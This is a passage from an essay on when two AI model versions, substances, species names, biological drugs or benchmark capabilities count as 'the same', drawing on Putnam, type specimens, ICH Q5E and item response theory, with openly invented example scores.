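| Outside tune | 80.5 | Yes | 60 | No |
| Student | 72 | No | 93.5 | Yes |

On the knowledge test, Base matches R1 and R1 matches R1.1, but Base and R1.1 are 2.5 points apart and do not match. Only R1-q, R1.1 and Rerun match R1 on both tests. Rerun therefore counts as the same model as R1 by behaviour, though not by descent. Outside tune counts as the same model by descent but not by behaviour.

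Another test can remove versions from this group but can't add any. If the tester compared answers question by question, Rerun would probably be the first version removed, since reruns with similar scores get different questions wrong. With enough tests, or a small enough tolerance, no other version matches R1.

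## Sameness by comparison with a reference example

A developer can point to one file and declare that R1 is the model in that file and anything of the same kind, even if the developer can't list the properties that make a model R1. People named water and gold in roughly this way long before anyone could analyse them, and a well-known theory of meaning builds on that fact.

### Naming a kind by pointing at a sample

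The American philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed the theory in the 1970s. The established view had been that a word such as "water" applies to whatever fits the description speakers have in mind, perhaps a clear, drinkable liquid that falls as rain. Kripke and Putnam held instead that somebody first attaches the word to a sample, in an event philosophers call a dubbing. The word then applies to anything that bears the right sameness relation to the sample, whatever people believe about it. Later speakers learn the word from earlier ones, in a chain that leads back to the dubbing, and don't need to know much about what they are naming. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of people who refer to Cicero despite their ignorance of him.

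Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, supports the theory with a story about a planet called Twin Earth. It is just like Earth, except that the liquid in its lakes and seas has a long chemical formula, abbreviated XYZ, instead of H₂O. XYZ tastes like water and quenches thirst, and English speakers there call it "water". In 1750, a man on Earth and his exact double on Twin Earth have the same thoughts about the liquid each calls "water", and no chemist on either planet could tell the two liquids apart. Putnam concludes that the word still refers to H₂O when the man on Earth uses it and to XYZ when his double does. Most philosophers have shared the intuition that XYZ is not water, according to *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021).

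Putnam also admits that he can't tell an elm from a beech, although his word "elm" applies only to elms. *Meaning and Reference* (Putnam, 1973) explains this by a "division of linguistic labor", in which ordinary speakers rely on the few people who can tell the difference. Similarly, few customers of an AI service could tell R1 from R1-q by the answers, but they can use the name "R1" and rely on the developer, who can compare the files, to say which model is R1.

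### The sample and the relation

When Putnam points to a glass and says "this liquid is called water", the glass provides the sample, and the word "liquid" means that anything else must be the same liquid as the sample to count as water. If the glass turns out to hold gin, he doesn't intend his definition to stand, because he meant to point at the stuff that he and other speakers usually call water.

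Whether two samples are the same liquid is a scientific question, and Putnam thinks that answering it may take any amount of investigation and that the answer may remain open to correction. He also treats "same liquid" as an equivalence relation, so any sample of water can serve as the reference. But when sameness means matching within a tolerance, the choice of reference can matter. On the invented knowledge scores in the previous section, Base matches R1 but not R1.1, so whether Base belongs to the kind depends on which of those two is the reference example.

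A sample determines what counts as the same only in combination with a relation. If the relation were "same temperature as", cold gin would count as the same as the cold water in Putnam's glass, and hot water would not. The result also depends on the relation when the sample is a model. The table takes R1 as the sample and changes only the relation, using the scores and the 2-point tolerance from the previous section.

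| Relation to R1 | Other versions that count as the same |
|---|---|
| Identical weights | None |
| Same pretraining run | Base, R1-q, R1.1, Outside tune |
| Same recipe | Rerun |
| Knowledge score within 2 points | Base, R1-q, R1.1, Rerun, Outside tune |
| Refusal score within 2 points | R1-q, R1.1, Rerun, R2, Student |

Every version in the test family counts as the same as R1 on at least one row. Comparison with a reference example therefore needs one of the other criteria (weights, recipe, descent or behaviour) to determine whether a version is the same as the example, so it is not an alternative to them. It adds a fixed point from which to compare.

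### One sample, many kinds

Suppose the first person to see an echidna points at it and coins a word for it. The animal is an echidna, but it is also a monotreme (an egg-laying mammal), a mammal and a vertebrate. Something has to make the new word apply to echidnas rather than to all mammals. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", because the speaker names the animal *as* a member of one kind, and pointing can't show which. Devitt and the philosopher Kim Sterelny gave the classic statement of it.

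The most common reply is that the speaker must also have a true description of the sort of thing being named, such as "this species of animal". Putnam seems to accept this, since his own example includes the word "liquid". But the reply gives up part of the theory's appeal, because a mistaken description could now make the naming fail. Someone who pointed at a whale and named "this kind of fish" might have named nothing. Supporters regard this as a strength, because attempts to name things sometimes fail, and a theory should explain how.

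Devitt gives another reply in *Type Specimens and Reference*, arguing that a name gets attached to its bearer each time someone uses it because they are looking at the bearer. More samples help, but they can't rule out the wider group on their own, since a hundred echidnas are also a hundred mammals. Speakers must also sometimes look at a platypus or a dog and refuse to call it an echidna.

Some philosophers deny that there is a problem, because a cause can work through one of its properties rather than another. A hot acid turns litmus paper red because it is acidic, not because it is hot. Similarly, an echidna might prompt the new name by being an echidna. It is less clear that this works for kinds nested inside one another, since any feature the speaker saw belonged to a mammal as much as to an echidna.

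People who name models can avoid most of the qua problem by stating how something must be related to the reference example to count as the same model. A developer could announce that "R1" covers any file with a certain hash, or any checkpoint trained from Base before June. The problem returns when a report refers only to "the model we evaluated".

### Type specimens

Biologists formally name species by example. A zoologist who describes a new species chooses one specimen, called the holotype, to carry its name, and a museum keeps it for others to consult. At Harvard's Museum of Comparative Zoology, a red ribbon usually marks these specimens, according to the philosopher Alisa Bokulich in *Understanding Scientific Types*. A holotype can be a single tooth or the impression that an animal left in rock. Name-bearing specimens are called "type specimens", though they are tokens in the philosophers'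 sense, since each is one particular object.

*Attaching Names to Biological Species* (2021) points out that a type specimen need not be typical of its species. According to the American Museum of Natural History's *Just Our Types*, the type specimen for *Homo sapiens* is the Swedish naturalist Carl Linnaeus, chosen long after the species got its name. Other people don't have to resemble him to belong to the species.

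The International Commission on Zoological Nomenclature (ICZN) writes the rules for animal names, which tie each species name to a reference example called the type specimen. Zoologists remain free to decide how much variation a species includes. The specimen determines only which name a species gets, so if a zoologist decides that one species is really two, the one that includes the specimen keeps the old name.

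### Can a type specimen belong to the wrong species?

In 2001, the philosopher Alex Levine described an apparent paradox. A type specimen seems to belong to its species only contingently, meaning that it might not have belonged to it. But if a species name always applies to whatever species includes its type specimen, the specimen apparently can't fall outside the species with that name. Joseph LaPorte replied that Levine had conflated two claims. One is that, necessarily, any species with a type specimen includes that specimen. The other is that the species could not have existed without that particular animal in it, which is false because the animal might never have been born.

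Haber (2012), in *How to misidentify a type specimen*, used a dispute about Californian garter snakes to argue that even the claim LaPorte accepted is false. Zoologists had long used the name *infernalis* for a common red-sided snake of the coast, and *tetrataenia* for an endangered snake of the San Francisco Peninsula. In 1995, two zoologists showed that the type specimen for *infernalis*, which dated from 1835 and was in a Paris museum, was probably one of the endangered snakes. Under the usual rules, the endangered snake would have taken over the name *infernalis*, and the common one would have needed a new name. Other zoologists petitioned against this, and in 2000 the ICZN kept both names in their familiar use and recognised a new type specimen for *infernalis*.

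Haber saw this as a type specimen that didn't belong to the group it named. Joeri Witteveen disagreed, arguing that the Paris specimen's name had belonged to the Peninsula snakes all along and that zoologists had been wrong about that. The ICZN's ruling then ended the specimen's role as a type, so it was never both the type of *infernalis* and outside the group the name referred to.

Devitt thinks Haber reached the right conclusion for the wrong reason. No ruling about names could change which snakes the specimen belonged with, and he points out that the zoologists never considered that the coastal snakes might not be *infernalis*. They argued only about which names to use in future. Devitt holds that a word's reference depends on how people use it, and that an official definition fails if enough people use the word differently. For example, "Madagascar" named part of the African mainland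 until, as the story goes, Marco Polo mistakenly applied it to the island.

The two sides agree about the snakes but disagree about whether the rules or everyday usage fixed the meaning of "infernalis" in 1995. One of Devitt's reviewers suggested that taxonomists distinguish between how people use a name and what it validly designates. Devitt rejects this as beside the point, but it seems a reasonable way to settle the dispute, since the name's official reference could have differed from its customary one. Witteveen et al. (2020) claim that errors about a group's identity depend on the institutions of the time, so taxonomists today can be wrong in a way that Linnaeus could not.

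### The tested model as a type specimen

A safety report on R1 could treat the checkpoint it tested as the type specimen for the name "R1". R1.1 would then count as R1 only if it were related to that checkpoint in some specified way, and the developer couldn't transfer the name to R2 without openly replacing the specimen.

The confusion over Claude Mythos Preview resembles the garter snake case, because one name covered both an early version and the much stronger one that partners received. Under a strict type rule, the name might belong to the early version, although most people who used it meant the stronger one. Under the ICZN's *Article 75. Neotypes*, if a type specimen conflicts with prevailing usage and the conflict threatens the stability of names, a zoologist should keep to that usage and ask the Commission for a replacement. Model names have no such commission, so the decision falls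 to the developer.

A type specimen also provides less information about its kind than a tested model seems to. A zoologist wouldn't estimate the average length of a snake species from its type specimen alone. Similarly, choosing the tested checkpoint as the reference for "R1" settles what the name refers to but gives no evidence that other versions called R1 would get the same results.

### Models as yardsticks

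When people call a new model "GPT-4-level", they are using OpenAI's GPT-4 as a standard of ability, much as people once used a metal bar in France to define the metre. Unlike a type specimen, a standard of measurement must stay constant in the property it is used to measure. The bar had to stay the same length, whereas Linnaeus's height doesn't matter to his role as a type specimen.

The kilogram shows how hard it is to judge sameness by comparison with a reference example. From 1889 to 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of one metal cylinder kept near Paris. Metrologists knew that the cylinder collected dirt from the air, so they specified how to clean it before use. They also compared it with its copies, and found that the copies were gaining about half a microgram a year relative to it. By definition, the original's mass could not change. But as Bokulich recounts, metrologists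 thought it more likely that the original was losing mass than that all the copies were gaining it. They eventually redefined the kilogram using a constant of physics.

"GPT-4-level" is a much looser standard. Lingjiao Chen and colleagues found differences between GPT-4's March and June 2023 versions, so the claim must include a snapshot. It must also include a test, a harness (the software around the model during the test) and a tolerance. Even then, people often use the phrase to mean "at least as good as GPT-4", which is not a sameness relation, because a model can be better than GPT-4 and still meet it. The EU's "safe reference models" and the examples developers use to define capability levels also rely on such comparisons and need the same details.

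### When the reference model is gone

If a developer withdraws R1 from sale and keeps its weights, the reference still exists, but nobody outside the company can check a claim against it. The ICZN guards against this when zoologists replace a type specimen. The replacement, called a neotype, must belong to a recognised institution that makes its specimens accessible for study.

If the developer deletes the weights, the loss is usually worse than that of a type specimen, because a species normally outlives any one specimen and a zoologist can find another. The ICZN requires anyone who designates a replacement to explain why they believe the old specimen is lost and how they looked for it. They must also show that the new specimen fits what is known of the old one and comes from as near as practicable to the same place.

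These conditions apply fairly well to models. An exact copy of R1 would need no such case, because it has the same weights. Without a copy, R1-q is probably the best replacement, because it comes directly from R1 and, in the invented scores, stays within half a point of it on both tests. Rerun is also close on both tests, but it comes from a different pretraining run. R1.1 also descends from R1, but its developer trained it further to change it.

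After R1 is gone, testers may still have its old answers. Model Equality Testing can work from earlier answers instead of a trusted copy, so a tester could use R1's to check a replacement, but only on prompts that R1 had already answered. Nobody can give R1 a new test, so if a better programming test appears later, any claim that a model is "R1-level" on it rests on a guess about how R1 would have done.

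If people repeatedly replace the reference model, the meaning of "R1-level" can drift, as a model's score did in the previous section's example of monthly updates. Checking each replacement against R1's recorded scores would limit the drift, as long as the test stays the same.

If a lost reference specimen is found after it has been replaced, the ICZN's rules restore its status once somebody publishes the discovery, unless the Commission decides to keep the replacement. An old copy of R1 might likewise turn up on a disk. If the developer had published R1's hash, whoever found the copy could use it to prove that the copy was R1. Otherwise they could only compare its answers with the saved ones.

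## What chemists count as the same substance

Putnam's account of the word "water" depends on the relation "same liquid as", which he left to scientists to work out. Chemists seem to have done so, identifying gold as whatever has atomic number 79 and water as H₂O. But they settled on atomic number for gold only about a century ago, after an argument, and philosophers of chemistry still dispute whether water is H₂O.

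### Isotopes and atomic number

Dmitri Mendeleev, who devised the periodic table, wanted to know what stays the same when an element enters a compound. Chlorine is a poisonous green gas, but the gas disappears when chlorine forms table salt, so the element can't simply be the gas. Hendry explains in *Elements, Compounds, and Other Chemical Kinds* (2006) that Mendeleev took atomic weight to be the property that an element carries into its compounds.

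In 1913, Frederick Soddy, a chemist in Glasgow, coined the word "isotopes" for atoms with the same atomic number but different masses. The atomic number is the electric charge of the nucleus, which equals its number of protons. About 76% of chlorine atoms have a mass of 35 and 24% a mass of 37, so the atomic weight that Mendeleev's contemporaries had measured, about 35.5 (0.76 × 35 + 0.24 × 37), was an average that matches the mass of no single chlorine atom.

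Chemists now had to choose whether to define an element by its atomic weight or its nuclear charge. Nye (2015) describes how Friedrich Paneth and George de Hevesy, working in Vienna, argued in 1914 that isotopes are chemically identical, because one can replace another in crystals and in electrochemical reactions. Kasimir Fajans disagreed, partly because thermodynamics predicts some differences between them. Paneth accepted that such differences exist, but in 1916 he still proposed defining an element by its nuclear charge. He imagined a chemist with two samples of lead, of atomic weights 207.2 and 206.0. If weight defined an element, the chemist could make a third element, of weight 206.6, by mixing the two, and any number of others by changing the proportions.

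The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) redefined "element" by atomic number in 1923. Some chemists had resisted this definition because they saw nuclear charge as a matter for physicists. In the 1930s, Ida Noddack pointed out that electrolysis can separate the isotopes of hydrogen, so they are not chemically identical. She proposed a table of about 260 "elements", one for each isotope.

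Noddack was right that the isotopes differ, but the size of the difference varies widely. Heavy water, which contains deuterium (hydrogen with an extra neutron), slows some biological processes by a factor of 6 or 7, enough to kill fish. Reactions with the heavier chlorine isotope are slower by a factor of only about 1.01. Hendry calls hydrogen "a monster, not a paradigm". For nearly every other element, the difference IUPAC chose to ignore is tiny.

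Philosophers disagree about whether IUPAC's decision reported a discovery. LaPorte, in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, rejects the traditional view of words for natural kinds, and Hendry retells LaPorte's story that reverses Putnam's Twin Earth. Scientists who have never heard of isotopes travel to a planet whose lakes contain heavy water. Fish from Earth die in it, so the travellers conclude that it isn't water. Meanwhile, chemists at home discover isotopes and decide that heavy water is water. LaPorte thinks the travellers made no mistake, because earlier usage had left the question open.

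Hendry replies that, given how chemists had already used the word, "hydrogen" included deuterium long before anyone had heard of it. When the French chemist Antoine Lavoisier named hydrogen in the 1780s, he prepared it by methods that collected atoms with a nuclear charge of 1, whatever their weight. He also wanted the names of elements to refer to something that survives in compounds and explains how they behave, and nuclear charge explains nearly all of that. The argument is strong for chlorine but weaker for hydrogen, because the weight of hydrogen atoms also explains a good deal.

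Schloeder, in *Do Kind Terms Denote Kinds?*, agrees with LaPorte that the question was open, and compares it with the word "mother". Until recently, the woman who produced the egg was always the woman who carried the child. Medicine has separated the two, and the older meaning of "mother" doesn't settle which of them it applies to. Schloeder concludes that Kripke and Putnam's theory must be wrong, because if a sample had fixed the meaning of "hydrogen", the question would have had a right answer. LaPorte thinks the theory can survive. The meaning of "the same model" may have been similarly open while most people met only one version of a model at a time, with one name and one set of weights.

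### Is water H₂O?

Two compounds can contain the same elements in the same proportions and still be different substances. Ethanol, the alcohol in whisky, and dimethyl ether, a gas in some aerosol cans, both have two carbon atoms, six hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom per molecule. Ethanol boils at 78.4°C and dimethyl ether at −24.9°C because their atoms are joined differently. Chemists therefore need to compare structure as well as composition.

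Comparing substances by structure brings back the problem of tolerance. Distances and angles between atoms vary continuously, so "has a similar structure to" isn't transitive, just as "weighs within a gram of" isn't. Hendry accepts this because the molecules of stable substances cluster around a few low-energy arrangements. The clusters have vague edges, but usually few molecules fall between them.

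Water has no isomers, meaning other substances with the same composition, but it raises a different difficulty because a glass of water is never just a collection of H₂O molecules. Some of the molecules in pure liquid water constantly split and recombine (2H₂O ⇌ H₃O⁺ + OH⁻), and others link up into short-lived clusters that resemble ice. The proportions change with temperature.

If the ions and clusters counted as impurities, pure water would hardly ever exist. Hendry adds that the ions give water its electrical conductivity, so if they were impurities, the conductivity chemists measure would not belong to water.

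Needham (2000), in *What is water?*, argues that chemists assign this changing range of molecules to one substance, rather than a family of related ones, because they first identify water by its large-scale behaviour and then investigate what it contains. Weisberg (2006), in *Water is not H2O*, argues that what counts as water depends on the context, and that chemists use more exact terms when they need to avoid ambiguity. VandeWall (2007), in *Why Water Is Not H2O, and Other Critiques of Essentialist Ontology*, argues that chemistry doesn't support the philosopher Brian Ellis's view that a thing's essential properties determine both what it is and how it will behave.

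To solve this, Hendry distinguishes components, which persist in the finished thing, from ingredients, which may not, like the eggs in a cake. Water is the substance that forms when H₂O molecules come together and interact spontaneously, so the molecules are its ingredients even though some break up. In theory, an H₂O molecule could turn into an atom of neon through a spontaneous nuclear reaction, and neon isn't water, so he adds the condition that two samples of one substance must contain the same elements. He also admits that his definition may be too broad, since it sets no minimum for how many of the molecules must survive. Hendry (2023) still holds that structure at the molecular scale makes a substance what it is.

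Needham and Hendry also disagree about whether a single H₂O molecule is water. Needham says it isn't, since it has no temperature and can't quench thirst. Hendry says it is, because someone who asks how much of the human body is water wants to include every molecule.

### Mixing as a test of sameness

Needham takes his criteria from thermodynamics, particularly the work of the American physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs. Using Gibbs's phase rule, chemists can count the substances in a sample without knowing anything about molecules. If a sample has *c* substances in *f* phases (such as solid, liquid and gas) at equilibrium, and no chemical reactions occur, an experimenter can independently vary *c* − *f* + 2 conditions, such as temperature and pressure. For ice, liquid water and water vapour together, this is 1 − 3 + 2 = 0, so the three can coexist only at one temperature, 0.01°C, and one pressure.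 If the sample contained two substances, the result would be 1, and the three phases could coexist over a range of temperatures.

The other test uses entropy, a quantity that rises when an isolated system changes irreversibly. Suppose a wall separates two different gases at the same temperature and pressure, with one mole of each (about 6 × 10²³ particles). Removing the wall lets the gases mix, and for ideal gases the entropy rises by 2*R* ln 2, or about 11.5 joules per kelvin, where *R* is the gas constant. If both sides hold the same gas, removing the wall doesn't raise the entropy.

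The rise in entropy does not shrink as the two gases become more alike. Two almost identical gases give the same 11.5 as helium and argon, a result known as Gibbs' paradox. Needham uses this result as a test, counting two samples as different substances if mixing them raises the entropy. The test requires no choice of tolerance, so a series of small changes can't go undetected. In practice, though, a chemist needs some way to separate the two samples again, and the law doesn't provide one.

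By this test, heavy water and ordinary water are two substances, and water made with the isotope oxygen-18 is a third. Natural water is a mixture of all three, though the rarer kinds are too scarce to affect most measurements. The test even separates two forms of hydrogen gas, orthohydrogen and parahydrogen, whose molecules differ only in how the spins of their two nuclei line up.

Needham's test and IUPAC's definition therefore classify some samples differently. Hendry, who follows IUPAC, counts heavy water as water because deuterium is hydrogen. Needham's mixing test is more like comparing hashes, since any difference counts, however small.

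### One protein, many molecules

A protein is a chain of amino acids that does most of its work when folded. In *Macromolecular Pluralism*, Slater asks which level of structure makes two molecules the same protein. The simplest candidate is the amino acid sequence, but one sequence can fold in two ways and do different jobs in a cell, and Slater thinks we would readily count these as different proteins.

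Classifying proteins by sequence can also divide them too finely. Fruit flies have two versions of alcohol dehydrogenase, an enzyme that breaks down alcohol, which biologists call "slow" and "fast" after their speed through a gel. Biologists treat them as one protein because they do the same work, though their sequences differ slightly. Folded shape is no better as a criterion, because proteins keep moving, and counting every shape as a new protein would make the number of proteins endless. For example, hexokinase, an enzyme that helps to break down sugar, changes shape when it binds a sugar molecule.

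Slater therefore favours sorting proteins by function, but he finds that functions are hard to count too. For example, one enzyme copies DNA and corrects its own mistakes, which could count as two functions or as the single function of accurate copying. He concludes that there is more than one legitimate way to classify proteins.

Havstad replies in *Messy Chemical Kinds* that a protein with two jobs can be one protein, just as someone who cooks in the kitchen and runs outdoors is still one person. None of the major protein databases sorts by function. In practice, scientists use a combination of sequence, structure and origin. They count human PTBP2 and marmoset PTBP2 as two proteins, even though the two have the same sequence and structure. Similarly, anyone who counts models by pretraining run would count an exact replay of R1's training as a second model.

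Within a single species, one protein name often covers variants with different sequences, and so different numbers of each kind of atom. Havstad points out that such variants fail Hendry's condition that samples of one substance must contain the same elements in the same proportions. If Hendry replied that most proteins aren't true chemical kinds, his theory would imply that chemists classify things wrongly, when it was supposed to describe how they classify them.

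### Changing how a biological drug is made

Many modern drugs are proteins, which living cells produce in tanks. A batch usually contains many slightly different molecules and traces of impurities. Manufacturers often change the process, for example to make larger batches, and then have to show that the evidence from earlier trials still applies.

Through the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH), the drug regulators of the European Union, Japan and the United States agreed on a guideline, Q5E, for comparing old and new versions of a biological product. It took effect in Europe in 2005, and the European Medicines Agency's *Comparability of Biotechnological/Biological Products* (2005) gives its text. The guideline covers cases where a single manufacturer can test the two versions directly against each other.

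The manufacturer compares the protein's structure, its biological activity, how antibodies react with it where relevant, its purity, and how it breaks down in storage. ICH advises measuring the same property by more than one method, each based on a different principle. The routine checks on each batch are generally not enough, because they are meant to confirm normal quality and don't describe the product fully. Some differences appear only with time. For example, a trace of an enzyme that cuts up proteins might escape every other test and become apparent only when the drug slowly degrades.

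The two products must be "highly similar" but not necessarily identical, and the manufacturer must know enough to be confident that any remaining differences won't make the drug less safe or less effective. Under Q5E, the manufacturer sets the criteria in advance, and the comparison can have five results.

| Result of the comparison | What follows |
|---|---|
| Highly similar, with no harm foreseen | The products count as comparable |
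| Apparently highly similar, but the tests could miss differences that matter | More laboratory tests, or studies in animals or patients |
| Apparently highly similar, with some differences that experience and data suggest are harmless | The products count as comparable |
| Apparently highly similar, with some differences that might do harm | Studies in animals or patients, since more laboratory tests are unlikely to help |
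| Not highly similar | The products are not comparable, and Q5E goes no further |

The European Medicines Agency (2007) describes the same order, starting with laboratory studies and adding animal or clinical studies only as necessary. Clinical data are more likely to be necessary if nobody knows how the drug works, if new impurities appear, or if a useful dose is close to a harmful one. They also matter more if patients will take the drug for a long time, because the immune system has more opportunity to react against it.

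Two other points in Q5E are relevant to AI models. First, a manufacturer should consider the combined effect of a series of changes as well as the latest one, and ICH suggests using material from the main clinical trials as a reference. Both precautions guard against slow drift. Second, if a change makes the drug significantly safer or more effective, the old and new products may not be comparable, even though regulators may well accept the new one.

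A generic version of a small-molecule drug is a simpler case. Aspirin has 21 atoms, and a chemist can establish that another company's aspirin consists of the same molecule. For most generic pills, the company then shows that the drug reaches the blood in about the same amount and at about the same speed as the original. Regulators commonly require the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the generic's average to the original's to lie between 80% and 125%. The company doesn't usually have to repeat the trials that showed the drug works, since the same molecule at the same level in the blood should have the same effect. Laboratory analysis may not detect every difference between two versions of a protein drug, so regulators also look closely at how it is made.

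### How far an AI model is like a biological drug

R1.1 looks more like a protein drug after a process change than like a generic pill. The developer has altered the process and can't tell from the new weights what the change did, so it runs a panel of tests on both versions. OpenAI reasoned that o1's last round of training was incremental and so the earlier results still applied. This resembles the third row of the table. When a manufacturer makes such a late change to its process and plans no more clinical trials, Q5E calls for a comparison as thorough as it would be for a drug already on sale.

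The analogy is weaker in other respects. A developer can copy R1 exactly, but no protein maker can do that with a batch, so Rerun is the closest thing in the test family to a new batch. Drug makers usually change a process hoping to keep the product the same, whereas developers usually train a model further to change it. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint completed a simulated attack that the earlier one could not, and a difference of that sort would make two drugs not comparable. Models also do not fall into natural clusters as molecules do. A developer could save a checkpoint after every training step between R1 and R1.1, and nothing would mark where one model ended and the other began.

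The most serious difference is that biochemists understand the link between structure and effect better than AI developers do. Biochemists often know which part of a protein binds to its target, and can judge whether a small change elsewhere is likely to matter. A drug maker can often avoid new trials because laboratory measurements predict what will happen in patients. Developers can read every number in a model's weights file, but they have no comparable theory of which changes would make it stop refusing dangerous requests. Comparing the weights of R1 and R1.1 can show that they are related, but developers can't yet use the comparison to predict behavior well enough to avoid new tests.

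The tests developers run on a model's answers are therefore closer to clinical trials than to laboratory analysis, since they observe the effects directly. If developers followed Q5E's reasoning, they would have to repeat most of these tests after almost any retraining. This would burden them less than it would a drug company, because a computer can run many of the tests without human subjects. But regulators approve a drug for particular illnesses at particular doses, while a general-purpose model has to respond to whatever people type, including prompts from attackers looking for cases the tests missed.

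## When two tests measure the same capability

If a developer retrains R1, the new model's test scores can be compared with the old ones only if both tests measure the same thing. Test makers often revise their tests and usually keep the old names. So we need a criterion for when two capabilities are the same, as much as we need one for models.

### What it is to have a capability

Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* that anyone who treats a benchmark score as evidence of a capability already assumes some theory of what being capable means. A benchmark is a set of questions with a rule for marking them. A model that scores 80% may know four-fifths of the material, or it may know all of it and misread one question in five. The simplest definition of a capability, which equates it with the score, does not distinguish these two cases.

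Philosophers have long analysed human abilities with a conditional, on which someone can swim if they would swim if they tried. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt this to AI. On their account, a model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, such as a style of prompt and a choice of settings, it reliably succeeds at X across many tasks when it tries. They count a model as "trying" to do X when its output is best explained by its being directed at doing X, without claiming that models have intentions.

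They also give a test for whether a correct answer comes from the capability being tested. Suppose a model answers "57" to "What is 23 + 34?" If it is adding, its answer should change when the tester replaces 23 with 24, and stay the same when the tester rewords the question as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" If the prompt had begun with an instruction to output 57 whatever the question, the answer would still be correct, but it would not change with the numbers, so it would be no evidence that the model can add.

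To test a model for a capability, the tester asks it many questions under several set-ups, discards the outputs that were not attempts, and calculates how often the rest succeed. The model has the capability if it succeeds reliably under at least one set-up.

A model may refuse a request that it is able to carry out. In the invented scores for the test family, R1 refuses 95% of dangerous requests and Outside tune refuses 60%. Harding and Sharadin think that training a model to be harmless mostly changes how often it tries, while its success rate when it tries stays about the same. They point out that such training changes the weights little and that further training easily undoes it. So R1 and Outside tune may be equally able to help an attacker, and a test of refusals doesn't measure that ability.

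*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability more simply, as a consistent pattern of performance across groups of similar questions. Evaluators then don't have to decide whether the model tried. But a model that consistently refuses would seem to lack the ability, which is a dangerous conclusion if someone can remove the refusals.

Harding and Sharadin discuss a counterexample to their own account. Suppose training worked so well that no prompt could get a model to try to write hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet it seems natural to say that the training removed the ability. They suggest requiring that some action practically available to the model would lead to the result, where an action is available to the extent that the model is likely to perform it. This handles the extreme case, but likelihood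 comes in degrees, so whether a model that attempts a forbidden task once in a million prompts has the ability depends on where the threshold is set. The threshold would have to be very low to account for an attacker who can send ten million prompts.

Excluding the questions a model didn't try to answer can also mislead. If a model attempts only 10 of 100 questions and gets 9 right, its success rate is 90%, but it may have attempted only the easy ones. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions.

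### One capability by different means

*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) treats capabilities as dispositions, which are stable features of a system that concern what it would do in various circumstances. Fragility is a disposition, since a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it, because it would break if somebody did. Glass and ice are both fragile, though their internal structures differ. If capabilities are dispositions, two models could likewise have the same capability by different internal means.

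Suppose one model adds two-digit numbers by working out the digits and carrying, while another has memorised the answers to all 8,100 pairs of numbers from 10 to 99. The first model can also add three-digit numbers, but the second can't. Whether they share a capability therefore depends on how broadly we define it, and a test limited to two-digit sums can't distinguish the two models.

Harding and Sharadin reach a similar result by imagining a man, Kevin, who seems able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. If he has memorised only the vases in the test, he can't detect forgeries in general. If he has memorised every Ming vase in existence, or uses a rule of thumb that works on all of them, they think it fair to say he can.

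Real models have had the narrower kind of success. Harding and Sharadin recount a 2019 study of BERT on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from others. Much of BERT's high score came from three shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its score fell when the researchers wrote examples on which the shortcuts gave the wrong answer. Other researchers found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of cause-and-effect questions.

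In these cases the means matter because they affect what the model does on questions outside the test. It is less clear that they matter when two models would behave alike in every circumstance. Harding and Sharadin concede that in that case no test of outputs can tell the capabilities apart. Someone who thinks genuine understanding differs from a perfect imitation would have to look inside the model and need a theory of what to look for.

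### Measurement invariance

In psychology, a test has measurement invariance across two groups if people of equal ability have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. Without it, a difference in scores may reflect the test rather than the ability. AI tests need the same property across models. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that testers can't assume it, because developers fine-tune models on different data and to different degrees.

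Suppose a general-knowledge test has 100 questions, 20 of them on law. R1 gets 14 of the law questions and 66 of the others right, for a total of 80. Outside tune gets 19 and 66, for a total of 85, because its company trained it on legal texts. This doesn't show that Outside tune has more general knowledge, since the whole gain comes from law. The five points are real, but they measure something different from a five-point gain spread across the test. The same paper accepts that benchmarks can still be useful for ranking models, which is less demanding than measurement.

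Comparing models that sat different tests is harder still, and psychologists have a standard way to do it. Item response theory is a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. According to *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), it could put AI systems on one scale even when they have answered different questions. The simplest version, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, gives the chance of a correct answer as

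P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)),

where θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the chance is 50%. If ability exceeds difficulty by 1, it is about 73%.

The formula depends only on the difference θ − b, so adding 0.5 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction. The zero of the scale is therefore arbitrary. Two tests analysed separately will generally have different zeros, so an ability of 1.0 on one may not equal an ability of 1.0 on the other.

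Test makers link the scales by putting some of the same questions, called anchors, in both tests. Suppose the anchors have an average difficulty of 0.2 on the old scale and −0.3 on the new one. The questions are the same, so the gap of 0.5 must come from where each scale puts its zero. Adding 0.5 to an ability on the new scale converts it to the old scale, so a model at 1.0 moves to 1.5. Its chance of answering an average anchor correctly is 79% on either scale, because 1.0 − (−0.3) and 1.5 − 0.2 are both 1.3.

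The method fails if the anchors have leaked into training data. The newer models then do better on the anchors, whose average difficulty on the new scale might come out at −0.9 instead of −0.3. The tester adds 1.1 rather than 0.5, which places the same model at 2.1. On fresh questions as hard as the anchors used to be, the tester predicts that the model will get 87% right, when the correct figure is 79%. The error also raises the scores of models that never saw the anchors, because every model on the new test gets the same adjustment.

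If only a few anchors leaked, the leaked ones will have shifted more than the others, and the tester can drop them. If they all leaked by similar amounts, the shift looks like a real difference between the tests' zero points. Test makers therefore have to keep anchors secret, which is hard when testing a commercial model means sending the questions to the company that trains it.

Linking also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability and that questions have the same order of difficulty for every model. Outside tune breaks the second assumption, because its legal training makes law questions easier for it alone. Voudouris and colleagues go further and argue that item response models, like plain averages, don't measure capabilities, because they don't show how performance depends on a task's features.

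### When the test changes and the name does not

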